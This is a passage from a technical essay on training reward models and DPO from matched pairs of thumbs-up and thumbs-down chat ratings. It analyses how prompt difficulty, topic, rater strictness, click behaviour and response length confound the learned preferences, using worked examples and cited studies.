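
| Responses | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 60 | 40 |
| Short | 40 | 60 |

Raters approve 60% of long responses and 40% of short ones, so the odds ratio is (60/40)/(40/60) = 2.25. Long responses make up 60% of approved responses and 40% of disapproved ones, which gives the same odds ratio. Case–control studies rely on this symmetry, because selecting by outcome changes how common approval is in the data but not the odds ratio.

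Matching does lose the approval rates. Half the responses in a set of matched pairs have a thumbs-up by construction, whether users of the service approve nine answers in ten or one in ten. It also drops ties. If we pair the long and short responses above at random, users give both the same rating in 48% of pairs, approve only the long one in 36%, and approve only the short one in 16%. Matching keeps only the last two groups, where the long response wins 69% of the time, which equals σ(log 2.25), as the formula predicts.

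The usual analysis for matched case–control data is conditional logistic regression. It gives each pair its own intercept, a number that stands for everything the two members share, and then conditions on the fact that each pair contains exactly one case. The intercept drops out, and what remains for each pair is

σ( θ · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

where z⁺ and z⁻ list the features of the case and the control, and θ holds the coefficients. If we replace θ · z with the output of a neural network and take the negative logarithm, we have the ordinary loss for a reward model. Training a reward model on matched pairs is therefore conditional logistic regression with a more flexible formula, and it depends on the same assumption, that the two members of a pair really do share an intercept. Here that means b(x⁺) = b(x⁻). Where this is false, the regression attributes the difference to the features.

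A researcher who starts from a feature, such as length, can check whether long and short responses had comparable prompts before seeing any ratings. But someone has to name the feature first, and a reward model is supposed to learn qualities that nobody has listed. Starting from the ratings lets the model learn them, but any difference between the prompts can then be mistaken for a preference.

### When a prompt effect does no harm

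A good objection to this concern is that it seems harmless for a reward model to learn q + b instead of q. A reward model's purpose is to rank answers to the same prompt, and b(x) adds the same amount to each of them. The ranking therefore stays the same, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal language model does too.

The objection is right for a sufficiently flexible reward model with enough own-prompt pairs. Such a model would assign 0.85 to every writing response in the invented log, 0 to every easy coding response and −2.20 to every hard one. These rewards reproduce the 95% and 90% figures exactly, and they don't favor any answer to a prompt over another. The large differences between prompts could still make reinforcement learning noisier. Rafailov and colleagues note that updates can have high variance unless developers subtract a baseline for each prompt, but the variance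 doesn't change the optimum.

Moved-prompt pairs place both responses under one prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels in the loss. The reward model therefore can't represent that one response came from an easier question, and it can fit the labels only through the responses.

Own-prompt pairs can lead to the same mistake if features of the responses correlate with the prompt effect. Suppose the system adds a caveat to 80% of its answers to hard coding prompts and 20% of its answers to easy ones, and that the caveats make no difference to users. In the invented log, 90 of the 300 approved coding responses (30%) and 410 of the 700 disapproved ones (59%) then contain a caveat. A reward model that relied on this feature alone would subtract 1.19 from the reward of any answer with a caveat. If two answers to the same prompt were equally good, it would give a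 77% probability that the one without a caveat was better, and reinforcement learning would train the language model to stop adding caveats.

A model that also reads the prompt could avoid this by learning to judge difficulty from the prompt. It would do so with unlimited data, because the prompt determines b(x) and the caveat adds no information about it. But when data is limited, the model will use whatever predicts the ratings most easily, and a caveat like "this may not work on your version" can be easier to learn from than the subtle wording that makes a question hard.

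The objection also assumes that the prompt effect is the same for every response. Users who state an opinion in the prompt may approve answers that agree with them, whether or not those answers are accurate. This changes the ranking of answers to a single prompt, so no function of the prompt alone can describe it. Users may also react more strongly to quality on some prompts than on others, so that a = s(x)q + b(x) with s(x) > 0. This problem is milder because the ranking within each prompt stays the same, but the optimal model multiplies π₀ by exp(s(x)q/β), so it moves further from the reference model on prompts where s is large. Both problems can also occur without matched pairs, and matching prompts more closely cannot solve them.

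### DPO has no place for the prompt effect

With DPO the objection fails even when the effect is purely additive. Its implicit reward, which takes the place of a reward model's score, is β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. Because the probabilities π(y | x) must add up to one, this reward satisfies, for every prompt,

Σ_y π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1

Among rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, exactly one meets this condition, and it is the only one DPO can represent. Adding b(x) to it would multiply the sum by exp(b(x)/β). For a writing prompt in the invented log, at the common setting β = 0.1, the "probabilities" of all possible responses would then have to add up to about 4,800 instead of 1.

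We can also see what DPO leaves out by applying its derivation to a matched pair. Let g = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], as before, and let π be the best model for the reward a. Then a(x, y) = βg + β log Z(x), and the log-odds for the pair are

aᵢ − aⱼ = β(gᵢ − gⱼ) + β[log Z(xᵢ) − log Z(xⱼ)]

DPO keeps the first term and drops the second. Since b(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it comes out of the sum that defines Z:

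β log Z(x) = b(x) + β log Σ_y π₀(y | x) exp(q(x, y)/β)

The dropped term therefore contains more than the difference in prompt effects. The final expression is a kind of average quality of the reference model's answers, weighted towards the good ones. It can differ between prompts even if b does not, for instance because the model sometimes writes an excellent answer to one prompt but never to the other.

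Without the second term, DPO can fit the data only by changing the probabilities of responses. To match the 90% preference for easy coding prompts over hard ones, it needs β(gᵢ − gⱼ) = 2.20, or a gap of 22 between the two values of g when β is 0.1. Making typical answers to easy prompts more likely cannot produce this gap, because raising the probability of some answers lowers that of others, and the average of g over the reference model's own answers is never above zero. A model can memorise the particular answers in its training data and raise their probabilities, but otherwise the gap has to come from the hard prompts, where the rated answers would become less likely by a factor of about 3.5 billion. For an answer of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), this is a drop of only about 10% per token, so it is more plausible than it sounds, though training would normally stop sooner. The lost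 probability goes to answers that nobody has rated, even though in the invented log the probabilities should not change at all.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, treat β log Z(x) as the value V(x) of a prompt. Their method estimates V(x) for each prompt, whereas they note that Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which also learns from single ratings, assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. They also show that, in their method, an error in V(x) shifts the log-probability of a response by at most 2/β times that error, multiplied by a factor that depends on how far the trained model's probabilities differ from those of the system that wrote the logged responses. This bound is for a squared-error loss on single ratings and doesn't transfer directly to DPO. The division by β is still a reason for caution,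 because at β = 0.1 an error of 0.1 in V allows a shift of 2 in log-probability before the other factor is applied.

### Whether similarity weights remove the leftover term

Yin and colleagues argue that Relative Preference Optimization can ignore this term because similar prompts should have similar values of Z, and pairs of dissimilar prompts get a small weight ωᵢⱼ, which should shrink the discrepancy.

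Their appendix writes the discrepancy as Z(xᵢ) − Z(xⱼ), where the derivation calls for the difference of the logarithms. This can badly misstate its size (values of 1 and 3 for log Z correspond to 2.7 and 20 for Z), but the reasoning has the same form once we correct it. The contribution of one combination to the loss is then

−log σ( ωᵢⱼ [ β(gᵢ⁺ − gⱼ⁻) + β(log Z(xᵢ) − log Z(xⱼ)) ] )

The weight multiplies the whole bracket, so if the leftover term is twice as large as the difference we want to learn, it is still twice as large after weighting. A small weight makes the combination count for less, but this helps only if the batch also contains a closer match.

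Even one perfect match may not be enough to remove the difference in b. In the earlier example with one identical prompt and seven unrelated ones, the unrelated ones held 65% of the weight at τ = 0.75. If the approved response answers an easy coding prompt and the seven unrelated prompts are hard ones, the weighted average of the difference in b is 0.65 × 2.20 = 1.43. Such differences can cancel across many batches if both sides contain the same mix of prompts, as they did in Yin and colleagues' data, but a real log may not have the same mix on both sides.

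The other half of the argument, that similar prompts have similar values of Z, depends on the kind of similarity. Yin and colleagues describe Z as reflecting how well the reference model answers a prompt. The two requests for irrationality proofs, for example, would be close neighbours, but the model would be much more likely to answer one of them well. They list the assumption of a constant Z among the method's limitations and suggest that a neural network could estimate Z.

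Another objective has room for a prompt effect, although its designers had a different purpose in mind. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, proposed Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), which replaces the probability of a response given its prompt with the joint probability of prompt and response. The logarithm of the ratio then splits into two parts:

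log [π(x, y) / π₀(x, y)] = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

The second part depends only on the prompt. A model could in principle fit the preference for easy prompts by assigning those prompts higher probability, which would be harmless in a system that only writes responses. Bansal and colleagues describe this part as a correction for the prior probability of the instructions but did not test whether it absorbs prompt effects. The same network computes both parts, so changing one may well change the other.

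### When one judge compares answers to different prompts

Bansal and colleagues developed JPO for data that looks like matched pairs but is built differently. They started with two datasets of same-prompt pairs, one of summaries and one of helpful dialogue. They took one response from each pair and paired it at random with a response to another prompt, then asked a judge which response better answered its own instruction. ChatGPT made most of the roughly 50,000 judgements, including the same-prompt ones, and crowd workers made 2,000.

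In one case, a dog owner asked why the dog kept scratching and got a reply suggesting dry skin and a bath, while another user asked for chili recipes and got a confused refusal. Both replies had lost their same-prompt comparisons, but a human judge preferred the one about the dog because it at least answered the question. When two responses had both won or both lost, judges preferred one of them in 71% of comparisons, and the other 29% were ties. Some of these ties may reflect unreliable judging, since the researchers also recorded a tie when ChatGPT changed its answer after they swapped the order of the responses.

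The comparisons between a winner and a loser are closer to matched pairs. A program that builds own-prompt pairs would label every winner as the better response, but the judges preferred the winner in only about 52% of these comparisons. They preferred the loser in 19% and saw no difference in 28% (the figures are rounded). Leaving out the ties, they preferred the winner in about 73% of cases. The figures for retrieved pairs could be better or worse, because the prompts here were random rather than similar, and beating one alternative is not the same as getting a thumbs-up. Still, these results show that a label from one context can easily fail to hold in another.

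Sun and colleagues view cross-prompt comparisons more favourably because these have larger gaps in reward on average. Their proof of this "utility diversity" assumes that the rewards of responses to each prompt follow a normal distribution. The gaps are larger partly because prompts have different average rewards. Even when the averages are equal, the gaps are larger if rewards vary more for one prompt than for another. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 for one prompt and 3 for the other, the average gap is 2.26 within the prompts and 2.52 between them. A second theorem shows, for a broader class of distributions, that annotators who do better on larger gaps will label cross-prompt pairs more accurately than same-prompt pairs.

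A label can be correct without being useful. In the worked case, doubling the variance raises accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%. If the extra variance comes entirely from differences between the prompts' averages, we calculate that the label favours the response that is better relative to its own prompt's average only about 65% of the time. The judge's accuracy rises because the comparison is now partly between prompts, which makes it easier. Sun and colleagues also conclude that comparisons should involve responses with fairly similar rewards, because their bound on the error in estimated reward differences contains the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is close to the probability of the preference. This factor is 4 when p is 50% and 21 when p is 95%.

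Human judges may not find cross-prompt comparisons easier, either. In Bansal and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed on 69% of same-prompt comparisons of summaries and 62% of cross-prompt ones. For dialogue, they agreed on 70.1% and 68.8%, respectively.

Sun and colleagues' experiments nevertheless favoured cross-prompt labels. The language models generated ten responses to each of about 42,000 prompts per dataset. A reward model, called the golden model, served as the annotator. It gave the correct label with probability σ(κΔ), where Δ is the gap between its two scores and κ, set to 1 in the main tests, controls the noise. The team used 40,000 labelled pairs to train three types of small reward model on embeddings of the prompt and response: one with the Bradley–Terry loss and two classifiers that predicted whether a response would win.

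They tested each reward model by having it choose among 500 responses to each test prompt and measuring how much the golden score of its choice exceeded the language model's usual level. To find out why cross-prompt training had an advantage, they varied the same-prompt pairs. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often produced reward models that gave no improvement, and cross-prompt training helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage largely disappeared, although cross-prompt labels did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps much like those of the middle-ranked pairs, so in practice many same-prompt comparisons may be between responses that are hard to tell apart.

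These results address the objection about additive prompt effects. The golden model's scores differ between prompts, so the labels contained a prompt effect of the form b(xᵢ) − b(xⱼ). The test ranked responses within a prompt, where that effect cancels. The reward models could read the prompts, and the prompt effect did not stop them from learning to rank responses. This supports the claim that a reward model can learn an additive effect separately, at least when the effect is a fixed function of the text and one scorer produced all the labels. The team did not train a model with DPO, so the results don't show whether the claim holds there.

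Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lack the common scorer. In the model that Sun and colleagues use to justify the Bradley–Terry formula, one annotator assesses both responses, with errors that may depend on who that annotator is. A strict annotator is strict with both responses, so the strictness cancels. In a matched pair, a strict user may have rated one response and a lenient user the other, so the difference in strictness becomes part of the implied preference. A judge who sees both prompts can also allow for their difficulty, but the users' clicks are not adjusted for it. A judge could call two of the responses in the invented log equal if asked which one better answers its own instruction.

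A judge's comparison also adds new information to the data, because the pair is chosen before anyone knows which response the judge will prefer. When a program matches an approved response with a disapproved one, the ratings already determine which is preferred, so the pair contains no information beyond those two ratings.

In one experiment on general instructions, Bansal and colleagues used no judge. They paired winning responses from a public dataset with losing responses to other prompts and used these pairs in place of real judgements. The JPO model scored 1.8 percentage points higher than a DPO model on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjusting for length. In the main experiments, where judges had compared the responses, JPO led by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, though with about twice as much preference data. With equal amounts of data, its lead on summaries was 4.2 points. The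 tasks differ too much to compare these gains directly, and the pairs without a judge again came from a dataset in which every prompt had both a winner and a loser. Bansal and colleagues also doubt that people can sensibly compare answers to very different requests, such as how to cook fried rice and how to steal a neighbour's wifi, and suggest choosing which responses to compare by how similar their instructions are.

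## Prompt difficulty, topic and the person who rates

Two people can send a chat system almost the same request and still differ in how easy they are to satisfy, because one may need something the system does badly and the other may judge more leniently. The topic of a prompt, its difficulty and the person who wrote it all precede the response. Each can affect both the form of the response and the chance of approval, so each is a confounder. Retrieval by prompt similarity controls for topic fairly well and for difficulty much less well. It controls for the rater only where a person's wording happens to reveal who they are.

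### Topic

In the invented log, users approved 70% of the writing responses and 30% of the coding responses. If a program ignores the prompts and joins approved and disapproved responses at random, it should produce roughly these 1,000 pairs:

| Approved response | Disapproved response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Coding | 490 |
| Coding | Writing | 90 |
| Writing | Writing | 210 |
| Coding | Coding | 210 |

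The writing response is preferred in 490 of the 580 pairs that cross topics (84.5%). The correct figure is 50%, because all the responses are equally good.

A reward model may learn to predict this preference from a feature of the responses. Suppose every coding response contains a code block and no writing response does. A model that relied on this feature alone would subtract 1.69 from the reward of any response with code. Given two equally good answers to a programming question, one with code and one in prose, it would assign an 84.5% probability to the prose answer being preferred.

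A model that also takes the prompt as input could attribute the ratings to the topic instead. Every response to a coding prompt in this log contains code, so the log can't be used to determine which explanation is right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a similar problem in which work-related prompts nearly always get formal answers, and they classify it as a lack of overlap. When two features often, but not always, occur together, a model can learn their separate effects from the data, but it needs many more examples.

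They measured this effect with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labelled pairs by a reward weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, hid the scores from the reward models, and varied the correlation between the two features in 15,000 training pairs. The hardest test used pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated features, 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem.

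Only pairs in which the two features point in opposite directions show which one matters more. If the differences in the two features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of zero, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9.

On real services, ratings differ greatly between topics. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict ratings from the use rather than the response. The developers decided against reinforcement learning on these predictions and instead used them as an additional score for ranking several candidate responses to one prompt. Those candidates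 all share the same use, so any effect that depends only on the use cancels.

Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* gives figures from a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, which used a classifier to infer from ChatGPT conversations whether users were satisfied. For every bad interaction, the classifier found more than seven good ones in self-expression, 2.7 in technical help and 1.7 in multimedia. If thumbs ratings followed the same ratios, the self-expression response would be preferred in about 72% of pairs with technical help and about 80% of pairs with multimedia. Thumbs ratings may follow different ratios, but a passage from the study quoted in National Review reports that requests for information or advice got better ratings from both the classifier and users themselves.

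Retrieval controls for topic better than for prompt difficulty or rater, because the nearest neighbour of a question about Python is usually another programming question. Cross-topic pairs arise mainly when suitable partners run out, and a caliper or exact matching on topic removes them.

### Difficulty within a topic

Exact matching on topic leaves 300 coding pairs if the program can't reuse responses. Of the 300 approved responses, 250 answer easy prompts and 50 answer hard ones. The program draws their partners from 700 disapproved responses, of which 250 answer easy prompts and 450 answer hard ones. If it draws at random, we should expect about 161 pairs with an approved answer to an easy prompt and a disapproved answer to a hard one, and about 18 with the reverse. The other 121 compare prompts of equal difficulty. The answer to the easy prompt is therefore still the preferred one in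 90% of the 179 pairs that differ in difficulty.

If answers to hard prompts contain more caveats, as in the earlier example, or more partial solutions and requests for information, such pairs also teach a reward model to penalise appropriate caution.

Suppose the program could also label each coding prompt as easy or hard, with some errors, and matched only prompts with the same label. If the errors have nothing to do with the ratings, the results are as follows:

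| Accuracy of the difficulty label | Coding pairs that still combine easy and hard |
|---|---|
| No label | 60% |
| 75% | 46% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 100% | 0% |

Better labels reduce the number of unfair pairs, but 90% of those that remain favour the easy prompt, because the labels don't change how often users approve answers to easy and hard prompts.

### Whether embeddings encode difficulty

The effect of retrieval therefore depends on how well similarity between embeddings indicates similar difficulty. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which uses embeddings to predict whether models will solve a problem within a limited budget, cautions that an embedding may have no single number that represents difficulty. Information about difficulty could be spread across many numbers.

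Results from educational testing are mixed. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared predicted difficulty with how often American students solved mathematics word problems in a national assessment. Predictions from two common encoders, BERT and DistilBERT, correlated with real difficulty at only 0.01 to 0.21. Word2Vec, an older method that represents individual words, reached 0.36 in grade 4 and 0.30 in grade 12, but −0.04 in grade 8. By contrast, *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reviews a 2019 study of medical exam questions in which embeddings predicted difficulty better than the other features.

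Subject matter may explain part of this disagreement. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) uses embeddings to check how hard English sentences are for learners, which depends on vocabulary and grammar. It warns that in science and mathematics, close embeddings may reflect similar wording or meaning rather than similar difficulty. Coding prompts are probably more like mathematics in this respect.

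Even if difficulty can be predicted from embeddings, that wouldn't show that retrieval matches on difficulty. A trained predictor can rely on the direction in which difficulty varies and ignore the rest, whereas cosine distance weights all directions equally. For two embeddings scaled to length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared distance between them. If an easy and a hard prompt differ by 0.1 along the direction that tracks difficulty, this adds only 0.005 to their cosine distance, compared with the 0.10 between the wedding toast and the best man's speech in the earlier example.

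Work on trained representations supports this distinction. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a linear probe, which is a weighted sum, to predict human difficulty ratings from a language model's internal representation of a question. It uses the full representation because a low-dimensional view did not visibly separate easy from hard text problems. *JE-IRT* (2025) instead trains question embeddings on which models answered which questions correctly, so that longer vectors represent harder questions. Length alone, used as an indicator of difficulty, gave an area under the curve of 0.73 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But embedding searches usually use cosine distance, which divides by the vectors' lengths and so would discard this measure of difficulty.

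### Measuring difficulty directly

For prompts with checkable answers, a developer can run the system several times on each prompt and record the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. Suppose the system solves half of its attempts at easy coding prompts and a tenth of its attempts at hard ones. If the developer makes ten attempts per prompt and labels a prompt easy when at least three succeed, the label is correct for about 95% of the easy prompts and 93% of the hard ones. With matching on this label, about 15% of coding pairs would still combine an easy prompt with a hard one, compared with 60% for random partners.

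The attempts should be new, because including the rated response would make the difficulty measure depend partly on that response's quality, which the pair is supposed to compare. They should also come from a system similar to the one that wrote the rated responses, since a newer model may do well on prompts that were hard for the original.

*Take Out Your Calculators* also describes language models that play students of different abilities. The share of simulated students who got a question right tracked its real difficulty better than direct estimates did. This method requires a correct answer, though, and most requests for writing or advice have no answer that a program can check. *Are You Doubtful?* (2024) estimates the difficulty of multiple-choice questions by combining features of the text with a model's uncertainty about its answer, which can be measured without knowing which option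 is correct.

*CharacterFlywheel* estimates the difficulty of open-ended prompts by generating several responses to each and measuring how much their reward scores vary, arguing that difficult prompts produce a wider spread in quality. Average scores were misleading because long conversations systematically scored lower. Selecting prompts by low averages also made role-play and romantic prompts four times as common as they should have been.

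Variance can understate a prompt's difficulty, because the scores may hardly vary if every answer fails. With a pass-or-fail score, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. That is 0.25 for a prompt the system solves half the time and 0.09 for one it solves a tenth of the time, so the harder prompt would look easier. Variance suited the developers' purpose of finding prompts where training could improve the model, but matching requires prompts on which users are equally likely to be satisfied.

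### People who write their own prompts

Even prompts of the same topic and difficulty come from different people. Suppose one user approves 70% of the answers to a certain kind of prompt and another approves 30% of equally good answers. If we pair a response from each and the ratings differ, the lenient user's response is the approved one 84.5% of the time, the same percentage as in the writing and coding example.

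When strict and lenient users receive the same kinds of responses, their differences add noise to matched pairs but don't favour any feature of the responses. The problem is more serious when users' strictness correlates with the kind of response they receive, which is the case Kobalczyk and van der Schaar discuss.

They apply the potential-outcomes framework to same-prompt pairs, with the prompt and both responses as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. To learn from such data what people would choose in other cases, they require overlap and no hidden confounders, among other things. Having no hidden confounders means that nothing unobserved influences both which texts people see and what they prefer.

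The last condition can easily fail when people write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and receive detailed answers full of jargon, which they like more than other people would. A reward model trained on this feedback may learn to score jargon highly for everyone. If researchers assigned the prompts at random, experts and lay people would still have different tastes, but those tastes would no longer determine which responses they rated. The measured preference would then be a true average over the population, although it might suit neither group.

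To apply the same example to matched pairs, suppose doctors approve 80% of technical answers about a drug and lay users approve 50% of plain ones. When a program pairs a doctor's rating with a lay user's and the two differ, the technical answer wins 80% of the time. Lay users might have approved only 20% of the technical answers, but they never saw any, so the log contains no such ratings.

There is good evidence that different people ask for different things. According to a United Nations University summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT users with typically female names ask more often for writing and practical guidance, and those with typically male names for technical help and multimedia. *How people use ChatGPT*, an analysis of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found large differences between countries, with health the most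 common theme in two of the four. Confounding would also require these groups to judge the same answer differently, and neither source shows that they do.

Retrieval can separate raters only by how they word their prompts. A doctor who uses clinical abbreviations will tend to be matched with other doctors, but retrieval can't distinguish a doctor who types "can I take ibuprofen with this?" from other users. Pairing only ratings from the same person would remove stable differences in strictness, but it requires a user identifier, which Anthropic, for example, removes from feedback. Few people also rate responses often enough to supply both halves of many pairs.

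### An experiment with two kinds of rater

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this kind of confounding harms a reward model. They used Anthropic-HH, in which people judged one set of dialogues for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The prompts also differ, since many in the second set try to provoke harmful answers. Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels so that each dialogue also had a judgement by the other standard.

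This let the team vary how closely the rater's objective followed the type of prompt across six training sets of 30,000 same-prompt pairs. The objective matched the prompt's original set half the time in one training set, which removed the confounding, and always matched in another, as in the original data. All the reward models received the rater's objective as an input.

They compared three designs, all using fixed embeddings from Llama 3, an open language model. The plain design added the objective to the inputs of a single network. The two-headed design had a shared network to represent the text and a separate output for each objective. The adversarial design added another network that was trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, while the representation was trained to make that prediction fail. This was meant to remove signs of the prompt's type that had no bearing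 on the preference.

The following accuracies are for test pairs where the objective did not match the prompt's type, such as a request for ordinary help judged for harmlessness:

| Objective matches prompt type in training | Plain | Two heads | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

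As the confounding grew, accuracy on these pairs fell towards the chance level of 50%. On pairs where the objective did match, accuracy rose slightly, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the plain design and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial one. A developer who tested only on the usual combinations would have thought the confounded data were better.

The adversarial design helped as long as some examples broke the pattern. With 90% matching, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training pairs broke it, and the adversarial design beat the plain one by 3 percentage points. With no such examples, it did slightly worse than the plain design, so changing the architecture couldn't replace the missing data. Removing all information about the prompt's type would also be a mistake, because what makes an answer good can depend on it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a summary should be more concise than a piece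 of creative writing.

Chat logs pose two problems that this experiment did not. First, they don't record whether a user is an expert or what the user wanted from the answer. The paper acknowledges that its method assumed access to this information, and suggests asking users to explain their choices or inferring their aims from earlier conversations. Second, the experiment used only same-prompt pairs, so its results leave out the differences in raters' strictness that matched pairs would add.

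### Who clicks, and after which answers

A rating also depends on whether the user decides to click. Users with strong opinions are more likely to click than neutral ones, as *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) observes, but strongly positive and strongly negative ratings need not be equally common. In the ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues used, a language model found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. The model labeled what users wrote, not their clicks, but the labels suggest that people voice complaints more readily than approval.

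Suppose a satisfied user clicks with probability s⁺ and a dissatisfied one with probability s⁻. Among the responses that get a rating,

log-odds of a thumbs-up = log-odds of satisfaction + log(s⁺/s⁻)

If the ratio s⁺/s⁻ is the same for every chat, the second term cancels when we subtract one response's log-odds from another's. Matched pairs would then imply the right preferences even if users were thirty times as likely to click when dissatisfied. The pairs imply wrong preferences only when the ratio varies with the prompt or the response.

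Suppose 80% of writing users and 80% of coding users are happy. If happy and unhappy writing users are equally likely to click a rating, 80% of the writing ratings will be positive. If unhappy coding users are four times as likely to click as happy ones, only 50% of the coding ratings will be positive. The writing response will then be the preferred one in 80% of the pairs that combine the two topics, even though both groups are equally satisfied.

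This is hard to distinguish from a real difference in satisfaction using only a log of ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated clicks on UltraFeedback, with click rates that depended on topic and satisfaction. The simple average of the ratings missed the true average quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Without outside information about click rates, statistical models that grouped chats by topic still missed it by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and click rates fit the same counts. Rough prior information about how often people clicked each button reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

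Matching needs less information than this, since it doesn't have to recover the average quality. If click rates differ between topics but not within them, pairs from the same topic are fair even when nobody knows the rates. But click rates can also depend on the response, and matching prompts can't correct that. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer. If satisfied users click a third as often after a clarifying question, and dissatisfied users click as often as usual, then a direct answer will beat an equally satisfactory clarifying question in 75% of pairs, even if the two prompts are identical. The paper also reports that many thumbs-ups came at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model could learn to favour those as well.

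Some bad answers may also be missing from the disapproved side. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which participants imagined various problems with an AI feature and looked for a way to report them. They readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When the answer seemed harmful or the problem technical, some looked for a reporting option or customer support instead. Matched pairs may therefore contain too few examples of the worst failures.

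The mix of ratings also changes over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. The share about software development fell, and the researchers suggest that programmers may have had fewer complaints as the models improved. A program that pairs an approval from one month with a disapproval from another may therefore compare different models as well as different groups of raters.

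### Differences that need no matching

Most differences between two prompts are harmless, because a difference distorts the comparison only if it affects approval. Suppose half the writing prompts in the invented log concern weddings and half concern birthdays, and users approve 70% of the responses to each. The responses will use very different words, but when a pair combines the two occasions, the wedding response will be preferred half the time. If the approval rates were 70% for weddings and 68% for birthdays, it would be preferred in 52% of such pairs, a small error compared with that for difficulty, where the figure was 90%.

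Insisting on the same occasion would therefore gain little, and it could do harm if the only partners left differ more in difficulty.

Sometimes a variable affects approval but doesn't explain the result. Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-ups. These were concentrated in subjects like relationships and health, so the subject might have accounted for the higher ratings. The researchers considered adjusting for subject, but found the same pattern in every subject and reported only the combined figures. This rules out the mix of subjects as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences between the people who rated within each subject.

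## Response length as a bias and as part of quality

Prompt length is fixed before the system starts to write, so it is a possible confounder, like topic or difficulty. Users who write long prompts may explain what they want more clearly and be easier to satisfy, and controlling for prompt length makes a comparison fairer. Response length is part of what the user rates, so controlling for it changes what is being compared.

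### Why longer responses may get more approval

Length and approval can be correlated because both depend on the prompt. Suppose that in the invented log 80% of the writing responses and 20% of the coding responses are long, and that no user cares about length. Then 620 of the 1,000 approved responses are long, compared with 380 of the 1,000 disapproved ones. If a program pairs approved and disapproved responses at random, the long response is the preferred one in 73% of the pairs that differ in length. Topic is the confounder here, and exact matching on it brings the figure back to 50%.

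A longer response may also contain something useful, such as a worked example. Length is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause (which response the system showed) influences an effect (the rating). Finally, raters may reward length itself, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough even when it is padded. Developers usually want to remove this last bias.

Ratings alone can't show whether users prefer long responses for their content or for their length. In the earlier comparison of 100 long and 100 short responses to nearly identical prompts, users approved 60% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones. Suppose 75 of the long responses and 25 of the short ones contain a worked example, and users approve 70% of responses with an example and 30% of those without, whatever their length. The approval rates would then be 60% and 40%, but they could also be 60% and 40% if users ignored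 the examples and liked long answers. A developer should want more worked examples in the first case and discount length in the second.

If the two responses in every pair have the same length, length can't predict which one is preferred, whether it would otherwise have done so because of the prompt, the content or the raters' taste. A reward model can still learn that worked examples are good from pairs of long responses in which only one has an example. But no pair compares a long response that has an example with a short one that doesn't, so the model can't learn whether the example is worth the extra words.

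How to treat length therefore depends on the question. To learn how much a model should write, a developer needs to keep the effect of content and adjust only for the prompt. To find out whether a reward model gives padded responses higher scores, the developer should hold the content fixed and vary the length. Comparing responses of equal length suits the narrower question of which one makes better use of a given amount of space.

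### What length balancing costs

Even when both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the longer one tends to win. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer response was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. The prompt can't explain this, so the cause must be the responses' content, a taste for length, or both.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested length balancing on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. They made the distribution of length differences symmetric in steps of 10 tokens, so that the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. They compared this method with an ordinary reward model and with their own adaptive one.

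| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors where people chose the shorter response | Errors in the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
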